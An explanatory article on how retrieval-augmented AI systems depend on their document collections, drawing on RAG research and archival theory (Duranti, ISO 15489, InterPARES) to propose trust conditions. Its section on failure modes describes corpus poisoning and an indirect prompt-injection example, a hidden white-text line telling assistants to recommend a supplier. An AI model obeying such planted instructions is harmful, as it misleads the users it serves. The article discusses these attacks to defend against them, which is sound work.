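# What makes a retrieval corpus trustworthy enough to ground an AI system

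## How an AI system relies on a retrieval corpus

A retrieval corpus is the collection of documents an AI system searches for passages to base its answers on. It may be a hospital's clinical guidelines, a company's shared drives and mail, or whatever pages a web search returns. Systems use one because the language model that writes the answers learned from text that ends at some date and leaves out most private documents. Users usually see the answer and perhaps a few links, but how far they should believe the answer depends on documents they have not read. Archivists have long faced a version of this problem, since readers have to decide whether to trust a record they did not see being made.

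AI systems usually draw on a corpus through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages that match a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), using Wikipedia as the corpus. They considered it an advantage that people can read the indexed text and edit it, which updates the system without retraining the model. Anyone else who can get a document into the index can also update the system this way.

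### From document to answer

When a shop employee asks the company's assistant how many days customers have to return goods, much of what decides the answer has already happened. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) divides retrieval-augmented generation into an indexing phase, which runs in advance, and a generation phase, which runs for each question.

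Indexing begins with ingestion, which converts source documents into a searchable form. Software extracts plain text from web pages, word-processor files and PDFs, and uses optical character recognition on scanned paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata (labels attached to the text). If the extraction drops a date, or the word "draft" in a page header, later steps cannot take it into account.

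Next the software splits the text into passages, often called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. *Retrieval*, OpenAI's guide to its search service for developers, gives a default of 800 tokens per passage (a token is a word or a piece of one), with each passage sharing 400 tokens with the next. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) describes a system for utility regulation that uses passages of 500 to 800 tokens and labels each with its exhibit and the year of the case. Splitting can separate a rule from its conditions. For example, the sentence "customers have 30 days" may land in one passage, and the sentence that limits it to goods bought before March in another.

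An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The index stores these vectors. When the employee's question comes in, the same model converts it too, and the system compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

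cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. OpenAI's guide shows how this measure can find relevant text that keyword matching would miss. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", the sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" scores 65%, although it shares no keywords with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores only 28%, although it shares more words with the question than any other candidate.

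The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, a step known as top-k retrieval. Many systems add other steps. OpenAI's file-search tool for assistants rewrites the question, runs a keyword search alongside the vector search, reranks the results and, by default, passes at most 20 passages to the model. The utility-regulation system typically passes on 15,000 to 25,000 tokens, the length of a long document. The model receives the passages in its prompt, writes an answer and, if the designers ask for it, cites a passage for each claim.

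The original mathematics makes the dependence on the corpus plain. For a question x, a possible answer y and a retrieved passage z, one of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built computes

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the k passages. Each passage influences the answer in proportion to how well it matches the question. No term in the formula stands for whether z is true, or for who wrote it. Later systems mostly place the passages side by side in the prompt, which leaves any such weighing to the model.

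Similarity is an imperfect guide even to relevance. For *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues built pairs of documents for 250 questions. One document contained the answer among unrelated sentences. The other lacked the answer but repeated the name from the question near the top of the document. The retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in fewer than 10% of cases. They were older models, and current ones may do better.

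Drawing on reputable sources does not guarantee accurate answers. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) retrieved passages from PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia, and had 18 medical experts judge the results for 200 questions. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and the factual accuracy of GPT-4o's responses fell by up to 6% when it was given the retrieved passages. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewording the questions raised scores on several medical tests, which suggests that retrieval caused at least part of the problem.

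The system searches vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the text, rather than the text people can inspect. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) considers small devices that work offline and receive their documents in update packages. Computing vectors for 950 passages took about 29 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, so suppliers commonly ship precomputed vectors. The device then chooses passages using vectors that it did not compute from the text.

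Newer systems follow a less fixed sequence, in which an agent, a model that chooses its own next step and operates tools, can decide whether to search, grade the results and search again. Some agents search without an index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search raw files with ordinary command-line tools. It answered 80.0% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step search, compared with 69.0% with a vector retriever. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) also found that plain keyword search generally beat vector search on 116 questions about past conversations, though the results depended heavily on the software around the model. Li and colleagues still consider indexes effective for large collections that seldom change. An agent that opens the original file can see the date and header that splitting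 might have lost, but its answer still depends on the same documents.

### Grounding and truth

An answer is grounded when the passages supplied to the model support the claims in it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by asking whether a reader would agree that "According to P, s", where s is a statement and P is the set of passages the system cites for it. They deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on a similar idea. A response fails if any informative claim lacks support in the supplied document, and the model must not bring in outside knowledge, even where that knowledge contradicts the document.

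An answer can therefore be fully grounded and still be false. If the shop extended its return period from 30 to 60 days last month and the assistant retrieves the old policy, the cited document will support an answer of "30 days" even though the customer has 60.

Lewis and colleagues showed that a model's answers can closely follow its retrieval corpus. They asked one model who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. Accuracy fell to 4% for the 2018 leaders with the 2016 copy, and to 12% for the 2016 leaders with the 2018 copy.

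Models also make claims that their documents don't support, and improving the documents will not fix this kind of error. In December 2025 the best of 15 models scored 74.2% on the updated grounding test that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. The original version of the test also failed answers that dodged the request, so unsupported claims may not account for the whole shortfall. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) proposes one way to keep a model closer to its retrieved passages, but acknowledges that the method also makes the system more sensitive to poisoned documents, so the reliability of the corpus matters more.

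### Four ways a corpus fails its user

An attacker may plant a false document, or alter a true one, to make the system give the answer they want. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning. The planted passage has to rank among the top k results for the question and then steer the answer. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 studies by the point at which each attack or defence acts. Of the 64 studies mainly about attacks, 42 examine attacks on the corpus before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 mainly about defences examine ways to protect it at that stage. Most of the defensive work therefore begins after the bad document is in the collection, and a filter has difficulty picking out a fluent forgery that resembles the documents around it.

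A retrieved document may carry hidden instructions. For example, a supplier's leaflet might include a line, in white type on a white page, telling any AI assistant to recommend that supplier. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the model treats text in a retrieved document as an instruction rather than as information. The attack is possible because the user's question, the operator's instructions and the retrieved passages all reach the model as text in one prompt. Every factual statement in the leaflet may be true, so checking its facts would not expose the attack.

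Outdated or contradictory documents that stay in the index can do similar damage without an attacker. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the change from 30 to 60 days as an example and notes that the old and new versions match the question almost equally well. In tests on changing facts such as software settings, *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that ordinary RAG gave the outdated value 15 to 40% of the time when it had to answer.

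A model's ability to answer a question correctly without retrieval gives it little protection against an outdated document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had reversed, and looked only at questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval. In a medical comparison, one outdated document overturned 30% of those answers for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model, with no instruction to trust the document. Instructing the models to follow it raised the figures to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 no longer answered correctly 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously got right.

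The remaining failure is that a passage, even one that is accurate, current and genuine, reaches someone who is not entitled to see it. A retriever that ranks by similarity alone does not check permissions, and *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, warns that it can surface sensitive material that ordinary application permissions would have hidden. Controls can also fail. In early 2026 a fault in Microsoft's Copilot Chat let the assistant use messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels, according to the Microsoft notice quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). That fault was narrower than showing one employee another's mail, but it also arose in the software that decides what the model may see.

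### Who can write to the corpus

Who can add or change documents heavily affects which of these failures to expect. In a closed, curated collection, a known group selects every item, so an outsider has to get past that group or break in to plant anything. The more common danger is that the group adds new guidance and forgets to withdraw the old.

A closed collection can still contain text from a source that anyone can edit. Lewis and colleagues used a fixed copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, so later edits to the site could not affect their index, but the copy preserved whatever volunteers had written by then. They acknowledged that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual. Anyone who vouches for a curated collection has to ask who wrote the original text as well as who may change the copy.

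An organisation's shared drives and mail have far more authors. Almost every employee adds to them, mostly without thinking of them as a corpus, and anyone with an employee's address can add to them by sending an email. Drafts, duplicates and abandoned plans sit beside the documents that the organisation endorses. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant for office software draws on documents, emails, calendars, chats, meetings and contacts, and shows users only what they have permission to view. But the permissions may be wrong. Microsoft advises administrators to reduce accidental oversharing, make sure that every site has a valid owner and clean up unused sites. If somebody once shared a folder containing a salary list with everyone, an assistant that respects permissions can still show the list to the whole staff.

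Anyone can publish on the open web, and the operator of an AI system can't correct or withdraw a page. The operator can only choose which search engine to use, which sites to admit and how to handle the results. Models can do well under ordinary conditions. In the December 2025 results from Cheng and colleagues, the best model answered 83.8% of questions correctly with a search tool. But that score measures information-seeking in general, so it is weak evidence that a model will do as well on a topic where someone has a reason to deceive.

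Many assistants now retrieve from more than one source. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that search the web for questions about current events, internal documents for questions about the company, and code for programming questions. The same prompt can therefore contain text from both the staff handbook and a stranger's website.

### Trustworthy for which use

Whether a retrieval corpus deserves an AI system's reliance depends on the collection itself and on how people maintain it. Archival theory offers a starting point because it distinguishes a record's authenticity, meaning whether it is what it is claimed to be, from its reliability as a statement of fact. Some problems can also arise in the retriever, the model or the surrounding software, which record-keepers cannot control.

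Which document is the right one to retrieve also depends on the use. If a customer bought a coat under an old returns policy and is now in a dispute about it, the right document is the superseded policy. Ahmed and colleagues tested this sort of case with 50 reversals of guidance, giving models the same old document at two dates, one while the guidance was in force and one after it had lapsed. Dates alone changed the models' answers only a little. When the researchers stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched its answer correctly in all 50 cases. A collection that records when each document ceases to apply can therefore support questions about both past and current rules, which a collection of only the newest versions cannot.

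How trustworthy a corpus needs to be depends on the harm an error could cause. OpenAI warns developers that search results may include content from a deleted file for a short period after its removal. That delay might cost a shop a refund if the file is a returns policy, but a hospital would want a drug dose withdrawn as dangerous to be removed from the results before the system answers another question.

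## What archival theory requires of a trustworthy record

### Unbroken custody

Archivists can seldom check a record against the events it describes, which may be centuries old, so archival theory asks how people made the record and who has kept it since. The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson gave an influential answer to the second question in a 1922 manual. He relied on custody to keep records "free from the suspicion of having been tampered with", a phrase quoted in *Authenticity or Bust* (Duncan, 2009).

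Custody is responsible control over a record, and it is unbroken if archivists can name every holder from the creator onward. The Society of American Archivists (SAA) summarises Jenkinson's reasoning that the body that created the records has an interest in keeping them free from tampering, and that custody should stay with that body and its legitimate successors. *The Paper Chase*, a later archivist's restatement of the argument, adds that an office also wants to detect forgeries among its papers, and concludes that archives in responsible custody are "practically unimpeachable". On this view, forgery is nearly impossible while custody lasts. For example, a forger would have had few chances to alter a land deed that passed from a government office to its successor and then to a national archive, but anyone might have altered the deed if it had spent forty years in an unknown attic.

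*The Paper Chase* also gives a reason to believe the contents of such records. Clerks made them to get business done, not for historians, so they had little reason to slant them for posterity. Both arguments assume that people had little motive to falsify the records, but an office facing a lawsuit or a public inquiry may gain from altering its own files, and archives do contain forgeries. Custody also can't correct a record that was false from the start. If a clerk recorded a payment that nobody made, the entry is still false even if every later holder kept it unaltered.

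### Reliability and authenticity

That false entry is authentic but not reliable, as Luciana Duranti defines those terms in *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995). Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, calls a record reliable when people can treat it as the fact it is evidence of. An official who sees a reliable certificate of citizenship, for example, can treat the holder as a citizen. A record is authentic when it is the document it is presented as, which means that nobody has manipulated, substituted or falsified it since its makers completed it.

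In her account, a record's reliability depends only on the completeness of its form and on control over the procedure of its creation. For the form to be complete, most legal and administrative systems require at least a date, which ties the maker to the information at a certain time, and a signature, which makes someone responsible for the content. Rules for the procedure may specify who is competent to sign, require several people to record the same fact, or fix the route a document takes through the office and where it is filed. The stricter the rules and the more settled the routine, the more reliable the records. Authenticity depends on how people send and store the record afterwards.

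Duranti compares two memos from a manager to an employee. The manager signs one by hand and sends it through the records office, then e-mails the other directly to the employee without sending a copy to the office's files or requesting an acknowledgement. Both are originals, but the employee can act on the signed memo and ought to check the e-mailed one. If nobody controlled how an e-mail was created, adding a time stamp or an electronic seal only makes it an authentic record of an unreliable statement.

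Suppose a shop's branch manager emails the staff that customers now have 60 days to return goods, and the mail system seals the message. Anyone can later prove that the message has not changed since it was sent, but that proof does not establish whether the manager had the authority to change the returns policy.

A copy can therefore be as good evidence as the original, or better. In Roman towns, municipal officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and Duranti notes that this public procedure could make the register's copy more reliable than the original. Some drafts of official records are dated, initialled and passed through a routine of approvals, and these are often as reliable as the final version. A transcription of the content alone, without the record's form or a dated attestation, is highly unreliable. An official who certifies a copy gives it the same force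 as the document it was made from, but no greater force.

Duranti warned that offices were buying seals and time stamps to secure messages in transit while neglecting how electronic records were made. She judged the making of these records to be the sloppiest in history, with too many people taking part in each transaction and too many duplicates surviving. "Authentic, unreliable records are of no use to present and future users," she wrote. Users need to know that a competent person made the record under controlled conditions, soon after the event, and had a duty to get it right or a direct interest in doing so.

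"Of no use" goes too far, since an authentic e-mail is good evidence of what its sender wrote, and a court may want that evidence. The warning holds for readers who want to learn the facts the record describes. Duranti accepts the old rule that people may presume a reliable and authentic record to be truthful, but even for these readers it is only a presumption, because a competent official who follows every step can still be mistaken.

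### The four characteristics in ISO 15489

Offices meet these ideas mostly through ISO 15489-1, the international standard for records management. The second edition, which ISO (2016), the International Organization for Standardization, has since confirmed without revision, replaced one from 2001. ISO's 2016 text remains the current one. It lists four characteristics of records that count as authoritative evidence of business:

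- An authentic record is provably what it purports to be, and the person or system named as its creator or sender did create or send it, at the time stated.
- A reliable record has contents that people can trust as a full and accurate representation of the facts, and can depend on in later business.
- A record with integrity is complete and unaltered. Any authorised addition or deletion is marked and traceable.
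- A useable record is one that people can locate, retrieve, present and interpret within a reasonable time.

The ISO standard's advice on reliability shows Duranti's influence. Either people with direct knowledge of an event or a system that routinely carries out the transaction should create the record at the time or soon afterwards. The vocabulary differs, though, in that Duranti treats freedom from alteration as part of authenticity, while ISO gives it its own heading. ISO also adds useability, which covers search but also requires a record to keep its connection to the transaction that produced it and to the records of related transactions. A correct price list is not useable in this sense if nobody can match it to a year or a branch.

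A record's trustworthiness depends largely on metadata that documents its provenance, meaning where it comes from and what has happened to it. Some of this metadata, such as the creator and the business context, is fixed when the record is captured. The rest accumulates as people use, move or change the record. ISO treats a record without such metadata as lacking the characteristics of an authoritative record, however accurate its text may be. The metadata also needs protection, because someone who can alter it can make a forgery look genuine.

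Duncan, who worked from the 2001 edition, finds the definition of authenticity arbitrary and objects that a record cannot be authentic merely because someone claims it is. The definition does require proof, so the objection fails as stated, but the wording doesn't specify what would count as proof. ISO's later work addresses closely related questions. ISO (2026) sets requirements for storing electronic information in a trustworthy way, and in March 2026 ISO's records committee registered a project on records management in organisations that use AI.

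### Presuming and verifying authenticity

The fullest answer to how an archive can prove a record authentic came from InterPARES, an international research project that Duranti directed from 1999 to 2002 and whose teams included staff from nine national archives. Its *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) requires an archive to establish a record's identity, meaning the attributes that distinguish it from every other record, and to demonstrate its integrity.

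In archival theory, a record has integrity if the message it exists to communicate is unaltered, even if some of its bits have changed. How much else must survive depends on the kind of record. InterPARES gives the example of an e-mail, which can lose its original appearance and remain an authentic copy as long as the text, author, recipients and date are clear. A map has to keep its colours and layout because they carry part of its meaning.

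An archive can judge a record's authenticity in two ways. It can presume that the record is authentic from known facts about how the creator made and kept it, without examining the record. If those facts are insufficient, the archive has to verify authenticity by examining the record and comparing it with outside evidence. Archivists may compare it with a copy held elsewhere or on a back-up tape, look for it in a register of incoming and outgoing mail, analyse the text, study the audit trail (the system's log of who did what) or ask a trusted third party to testify. Verification takes far more work per record, so archives with large collections rely on presumption for nearly all their records.

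Eight benchmark requirements support the presumption. They concern the creator of the records, before any archive takes them over.

| Requirement | What the creator must have done |
|---|---|
| A.1 Attributes | Linked to every record the names, dates and subject that identify it, its tie to related records, the offices responsible for it, and a note of annotations and technical changes |
| A.2 Access privileges | Defined who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records, and enforced those limits |
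| A.3 Loss and corruption | Put procedures in place to prevent, discover and correct both |
| A.4 Media and technology | Protected records against decaying media and changes of technology |
| A.5 Documentary forms | Settled which form of record each procedure requires |
| A.6 Authentication | Where the law or the organisation needs it, laid down who authenticates which records, and by what means |
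| A.7 Authoritative record | Where several copies exist, set procedures that identify the official one |
| A.8 Transfer | Determined which documentation must accompany records that leave the live system |

The attributes in A.1 are more exact than the "author" and "date" fields in most office software. InterPARES distinguishes the author, who has the authority to issue the record, from the writer, who composes it, and the originator, whose electronic address it is sent from. If an assistant drafts a new returns policy, a sales director approves it and it is sent from a shared mailbox, only the director is its author. A.1 lists separate dates for writing, sending, receiving and filing. It also requires an expression of the archival bond, often a file number or classification code. The bond is the link between a record and the others that the same activity produced. If that link isn't recorded,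 a reader may find a letter of refusal and never learn of the successful appeal in the same case.

The more of these requirements a creator meets, and the more fully it meets each one, the stronger the presumption. InterPARES sets no pass mark. An organisation with firm access controls but no rule for identifying the official copy still earns some presumption, though a weaker one than if it had both.

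The law has moved in the same direction. Courts traditionally asked for the original document, where alterations are easier to see. In *Providing Grounds for Trust II* (2002), MacNeil, who chaired the task force, describes how amendments to the Canada Evidence Act let a party instead prove the integrity of the system that stored an electronic document. A judge can then infer the document's integrity from how an organisation runs the whole system.

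The list is based on expert judgement and common practice, not on a count of which safeguards had kept false records out. MacNeil's team began with a model of an ideal electronic record, based on diplomatics, the study of how official documents are formed and how to tell whether they are genuine. They then compared the model with live computer systems in four rounds of case studies. Many systems in the early rounds did not seem to contain records at all by the team's criteria, because their contents kept changing. The team also tried to classify records by the safeguards each type needs, but failed. For the general requirements, they drew on theory, earlier recommendations and the methods organisations used to support their own belief in their records.

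The case studies also give reason to doubt that organisations meet the requirements unprompted. Creators relied mainly on passwords, user profiles, audit trails and back-ups, and took more care over integrity than over identity. Many systems did not capture the archival bond. Interviewers reported that many creators felt confident in general technical controls, but MacNeil judges that in many cases this confidence was "clearly misplaced", given how few controls they had. She allows that some creators may have understood authenticity differently. The team could not assess the value of the audit trails because it had not collected enough detail on which actions they logged or what they stored about each one.

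### Why a retrieved record is already a copy

A paper charter can remain the same object for 500 years, but software breaks an electronic record down into stored data when someone files it and rebuilds it into a readable document when someone opens it. Either step can change the record. InterPARES's preservation task force, which MacNeil quotes, concluded that nobody can preserve an electronic record as such, only "the ability to reproduce the record". By this reasoning, virtually every electronic record that has been stored and retrieved has already changed in some way, even if no archive has touched it.

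Custody alone therefore guarantees less than Jenkinson supposed. A responsible office can hold the data without a break and still lose the footnotes from every file in a software update. InterPARES widened custody into an unbroken chain of preservation, which covers storing, maintaining, retrieving and presenting the record. The chain is unbroken if every step preserves the record's essential attributes.

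For the archive that takes over the records, InterPARES sets three baseline requirements, all of which it must meet before it can attest that its copies are authentic:

- B.1 demands effective controls over transfer, maintenance and reproduction. Custody must be unbroken, the archive must run and monitor its security procedures, and the content must come through reproduction unchanged.
- B.2 demands documentation of the copying: the date, the person responsible, the relationship between the creator's records and the copies, and the effect of the process on form, content, accessibility and use. If the archive knows that a copy is not fully faithful, users must have ready access to that information.
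- B.3 demands that the archive's description of the records covers the changes they have undergone since their creation.

Partial credit makes sense for the benchmark requirements because an archive is judging how somebody else behaved, often from incomplete evidence. Under the baseline requirements, the archive vouches for its own work, so it cannot reasonably certify a copy if it lost control of the records at some point or does not know what its conversion software did to them.

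Copies also vary in how much of the record they carry. A copy in the form of the original is identical to it. An imitative copy reproduces content and form but remains distinguishable from the original, and a simple copy reproduces only the content. The plain text that a retrieval system extracts from a document comes closest to a simple copy. InterPARES holds that any of these can be authentic if the official preserver attests to it. Duncan regards "authentic copy" as close to a contradiction, because a copy cannot recreate the experience of using the record in its original system. That loss would be serious for an interactive work. But InterPARES claims only that the copy conforms to the record it reproduces, which is usually what a reader of a returns policy or a table of drug doses needs to know.

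### Where trust comes in

Even users who rely on cryptography rather than on offices and archivists must trust the data they check against, as Lynch explains in *Authenticity and Integrity in the Digital Environment* (2000). They can test whether a file has changed by comparing it with a copy known to be true, but anyone with secure access to such a copy could simply use it. The alternative is a digest, a short string that software computes from the file and that changes if the file does. The user recomputes the digest and compares it with the one supplied. A forger who can replace both the file and the digest will pass this test, so a match is only as convincing as the supplied digest.

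A digital signature can protect the digest. It shows that someone holding a particular secret key performed a computation on the data. To connect the key with a person, the user has to trust the service that issued a certificate for it and trust the person not to have shared the key. The user can also check a claim of authorship independently, for instance in a national register of authors, but then has to trust the register. Lynch adds that trust in these parties comes in degrees, so a user should assign a level of confidence to each claim about a document rather than expect a single verdict on the whole.

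A digital signature also does not, by itself, show why the signer signed. As with a signature on paper, the signer may have written, witnessed, received, approved or agreed to the document. If a returns policy carries a signature made with a compliance officer's key, a reader still needs to know whether the officer approved the policy or only logged its arrival.

Digital signatures become harder to verify as a record ages. Lynch imagines an archive that in 2100 opens a digital object sealed since 2000. Experts can either trust the archive's note that it checked all the signatures on arrival or recheck them, which may require the history of certificate companies that closed decades earlier and of codes that mathematicians have since broken. If they trust the note, they return to something like Jenkinson's position and have to judge the custodian's competence and good faith. Lynch also writes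 that "An authentic document may faithfully transmit complete falsehoods," so none of these checks can show that a record's contents are true.

A year later, in *When Documents Deceive* (2001), Lynch applied the argument to search. He observes that older retrieval systems could treat documents as passive. Only trusted parties, such as library cataloguers, could add entries to the database, so designers did not need to plan for entries written to mislead the system. On the web, anyone could attach any description to any page, and some sites were already showing one text to the indexing software and another to human visitors.

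Lynch proposed making trust part of retrieval. A system could search only the sources that the user trusts above some threshold, or it could rank results partly by confidence in their source. Either change would let the system consider who wrote a document, which similarity scores do not. He distinguished trust in a source's identity from trust in its behaviour. Certificates can establish that a page comes from a certain company, but not that the company tells the truth. Rating services would not solve this problem, because somebody would still have to track how sources behave and then judge the raters. He also warned that if designers fixed the trust settings for everyone and hid them, the search engine would become a powerful instrument of censorship, so he wanted users to be able to see and change the defaults.

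### Objections to the archival account

MacNeil herself raised the broadest doubt about these standards. In *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* (2001), she traces them to seventeenth-century ideas about evidence, especially John Locke's view that how strongly people believe something should depend on the number, skill and integrity of the witnesses. Lawyers and historians came to treat documents as a kind of testimony, and archivists inherited that assumption. On this view, a record is reliable if its maker was close to the event, and authentic if its keeper has preserved the testimony intact. Both definitions assume that an event exists apart from the record and that a careful observer can record it without distorting it.

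Postmodern critics argue that records help create the reality they appear to describe, and that the rules for certifying records serve whoever writes the rules. A signature is usually read as assigning responsibility for a statement, but MacNeil shows that it can also be read as a way of closing off questions about whether the statement is true. Audit trails protect records, but they also let an organisation watch its staff. Standards that rank written records above oral ones marginalise the knowledge of people who left no written records.

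In reply, she accepts that reliability and authenticity are constructs of a particular time and culture, and argues that archivists should expect to revise them. But she keeps the standards because societies want officials to account for what they do, and that requires agreed ways of judging records. People can provisionally treat a statement as true in order to act on it, without claiming certainty. This is a sensible defence for someone who has to decide today which returns policy applies. The criticism is stronger when applied to what a collection omits. A hospital's complaint files may meet every benchmark requirement and still contain only the complaints that staff chose to write down, in the categories the form allowed.

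A more practical dispute concerns custody. From the 1980s some archivists, among them Terry Cook in Canada, argued for a "post-custodial" approach in which archivists control records without necessarily holding them. Electronic records depend on the software and working context of the office that made them, and much of that can be lost when the records are transferred to an archive. Archivists could instead set rules for description, access and retention, check that the office follows them, and leave the records where they are. Archives would also avoid maintaining every obsolete system their depositors had used.

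Duranti answered in the 1990s by defending the archive as a place. She appealed to Roman law, under which deposit in a public archive helped give documents their standing as evidence. When records enter the archive, they pass from people with a stake in their contents to a custodian without one, who can vouch for them from then on. An office that keeps its own records can change them, and may have a motive to do so once a dispute begins.

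The later standards partly support both sides. InterPARES still requires any archive that certifies copies to have kept unbroken custody of the records, while ISO allows a record's content and metadata to be stored in several systems, provided that the links between them hold. Duranti's point about motive applies to digital records better than her point about place, because who holds the disk matters less than who can alter a record unnoticed. For example, an office could keep its records on its own servers and deposit a digest of each one with an outside body on the day the record is made. If somebody later changed a record, it would no longer match its digest, but the outside body would have no way of knowing whether the record had been accurate in the first place.

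## Seven archival conditions applied to a retrieval corpus

The seven conditions below adapt ideas from InterPARES and Duranti to a retrieval corpus. Those ideas were not developed for AI assistants, and the adaptation is this reference's own. It goes beyond the archival texts on the withdrawal of documents and the date a rule stops applying. Because the list is new, nobody has tested it as a whole on a working system.

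### Three limits for one hotel room

Suppose an employee of an invented company asks its assistant, "How much can I spend on a hotel?" The company's files contain three answers. The signed travel policy allows 150 euros a night, an old wiki page gives 120, and a forwarded e-mail allows 200. If ingestion keeps the text and drops the headers, the retriever returns something like the left-hand column here:

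| Retrieved passage | What ingestion dropped |
|---|---|
| "Hotel costs are reimbursable up to 150 euros per night." | Travel policy, version 4, with the finance director's signature, in force since 1 March 2026 |
| "The hotel limit is 120 euros a night." | Wiki page of travel tips, which an office assistant based on version 3 of the policy in 2023; last edit September 2026 |
| "You can go up to 200 euros a night for the hotel." | E-mail from a regional sales manager to three colleagues about a trade fair in Lisbon in May 2026; a colleague forwarded it in June |

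All three passages are short, fluent and on the subject. The e-mail may well rank first because its wording is closest to the question. The signature on the policy was an image, so text extraction dropped it. The model has little besides phrasing to help it choose among the passages. If it answers "200 euros" and cites the e-mail, the answer is grounded but wrong for nearly everyone in the company.

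Simple rules don't help much. Choosing the newest document would select the wiki page, because someone corrected a spelling mistake there in September. A majority vote fails because no two passages agree. A person who saw the right-hand column would probably settle the matter in a minute.

### Graded and mandatory conditions

| Condition | What must be true | Archival basis | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
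| Identity | Each passage keeps its author, date, source, version and originating activity | A.1 | Mandatory for source and version, graded for the rest |
| Competent origin | The author had authority and knowledge, and followed a procedure | Duranti's reliability, A.5 | Graded |
| Controlled writing | Only authorised people can add, change or delete documents, and a log records what they do | A.2, A.3 | Graded for source systems, mandatory for the index |
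| Authoritative version | One copy governs when copies conflict | A.7 | Graded |
| Documented copying | The operator knows what text extraction, splitting and summarising lose | A.4, B.1.c, B.2 | Mandatory |
| Unbroken custody | The operator controls every copy from source to index, and a withdrawal reaches all of them | A.8, B.1.a | Mandatory |
| Context at use | A passage's origin and relationships reach the model and the reader | B.3, archival bond | Mandatory |

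The last column follows the reasoning of InterPARES, which grades a creator's past conduct but allows no exceptions in the archive's own work. Whoever runs the ingestion software and the index is in the archive's position. They can only estimate how carefully a supplier wrote its manual, but they control what their own software does to it afterwards. A company that indexes its own files is both creator and archive, so it can fix a weak document at the source, whereas an archive could only trust it less.

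Custody of a page from a live web search can begin only when the software fetches it. The operator can meet the mandatory conditions from then on by keeping a copy and recording the address and time. But the operator usually knows almost nothing about the page's earlier history, so the presumption in the page's favour stays weak however good the operator's records are.

### Who wrote the document, and with what authority

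Splitting a document into passages is the step most likely to lose its **identity**, because only the first passage keeps the header. Copying the document's metadata onto each passage fixes this. InterPARES calls for attributes that are linked "inextricably" to the record, but it treats the link as conceptual, so the attributes can be in a profile stored alongside the record. Keeping the same attributes in a separate register makes the evidence stronger, according to InterPARES, presumably because an error or forgery would then have to appear in both places to go unnoticed.

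Someone can check the condition by drawing passages at random, naming each one's document, version and author from the stored metadata alone, and then checking the answers against the source. Source and version are mandatory because several other checks depend on them. For example, if a passage has no document identifier, nobody can find it when its document has to be removed.

Versions matter for attachments too. InterPARES gives the example of a distribution list whose recipients change, where records sent to the first set of people have to be kept with the first version of the list. Similarly, if the travel policy refers to "the countries in Annex B", an answer about a trip in 2024 needs the annex as it stood in 2024.

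**Competent origin** settles the conflict between 150 and 200 euros. InterPARES defines competence as the authority and capacity to carry out an administrative action. Setting expense limits is the finance director's job, even though the sales manager may know what hotels in Lisbon cost. Forwarding makes the origin harder to identify because mail software lists the colleague who forwarded the message as its sender. The manager's name then appears only in the body, perhaps in a different passage.

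This condition usually fails before ingestion starts, in offices where anyone can announce a rule in any form. Ingestion then hides the failure by storing a signed policy and a casual message as the same kind of object. Requirement A.5 addresses this by having the organisation, not the individual officer, decide which form of document each procedure needs. If expense limits are valid only in numbered policies, software can flag a limit that arrives in another form. The operator can check the condition by listing which office may set each kind of rule, then measuring how many of the passages retrieved on that subject came from that office. Grading suits this condition because much useful knowledge, such as an engineer's note on how to restart a printer, has no official author and needs none.

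### Who can change it, and which copy governs

An organisation enforces the access limits in A.2 by keeping an audit trail that logs every action except, possibly, viewing. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* adds that the rules should specify which additions people may make to a completed record, and that any addition should be recognisable as one. Wikis, by contrast, often show readers one continuous text, and only the page history shows who changed the 120.

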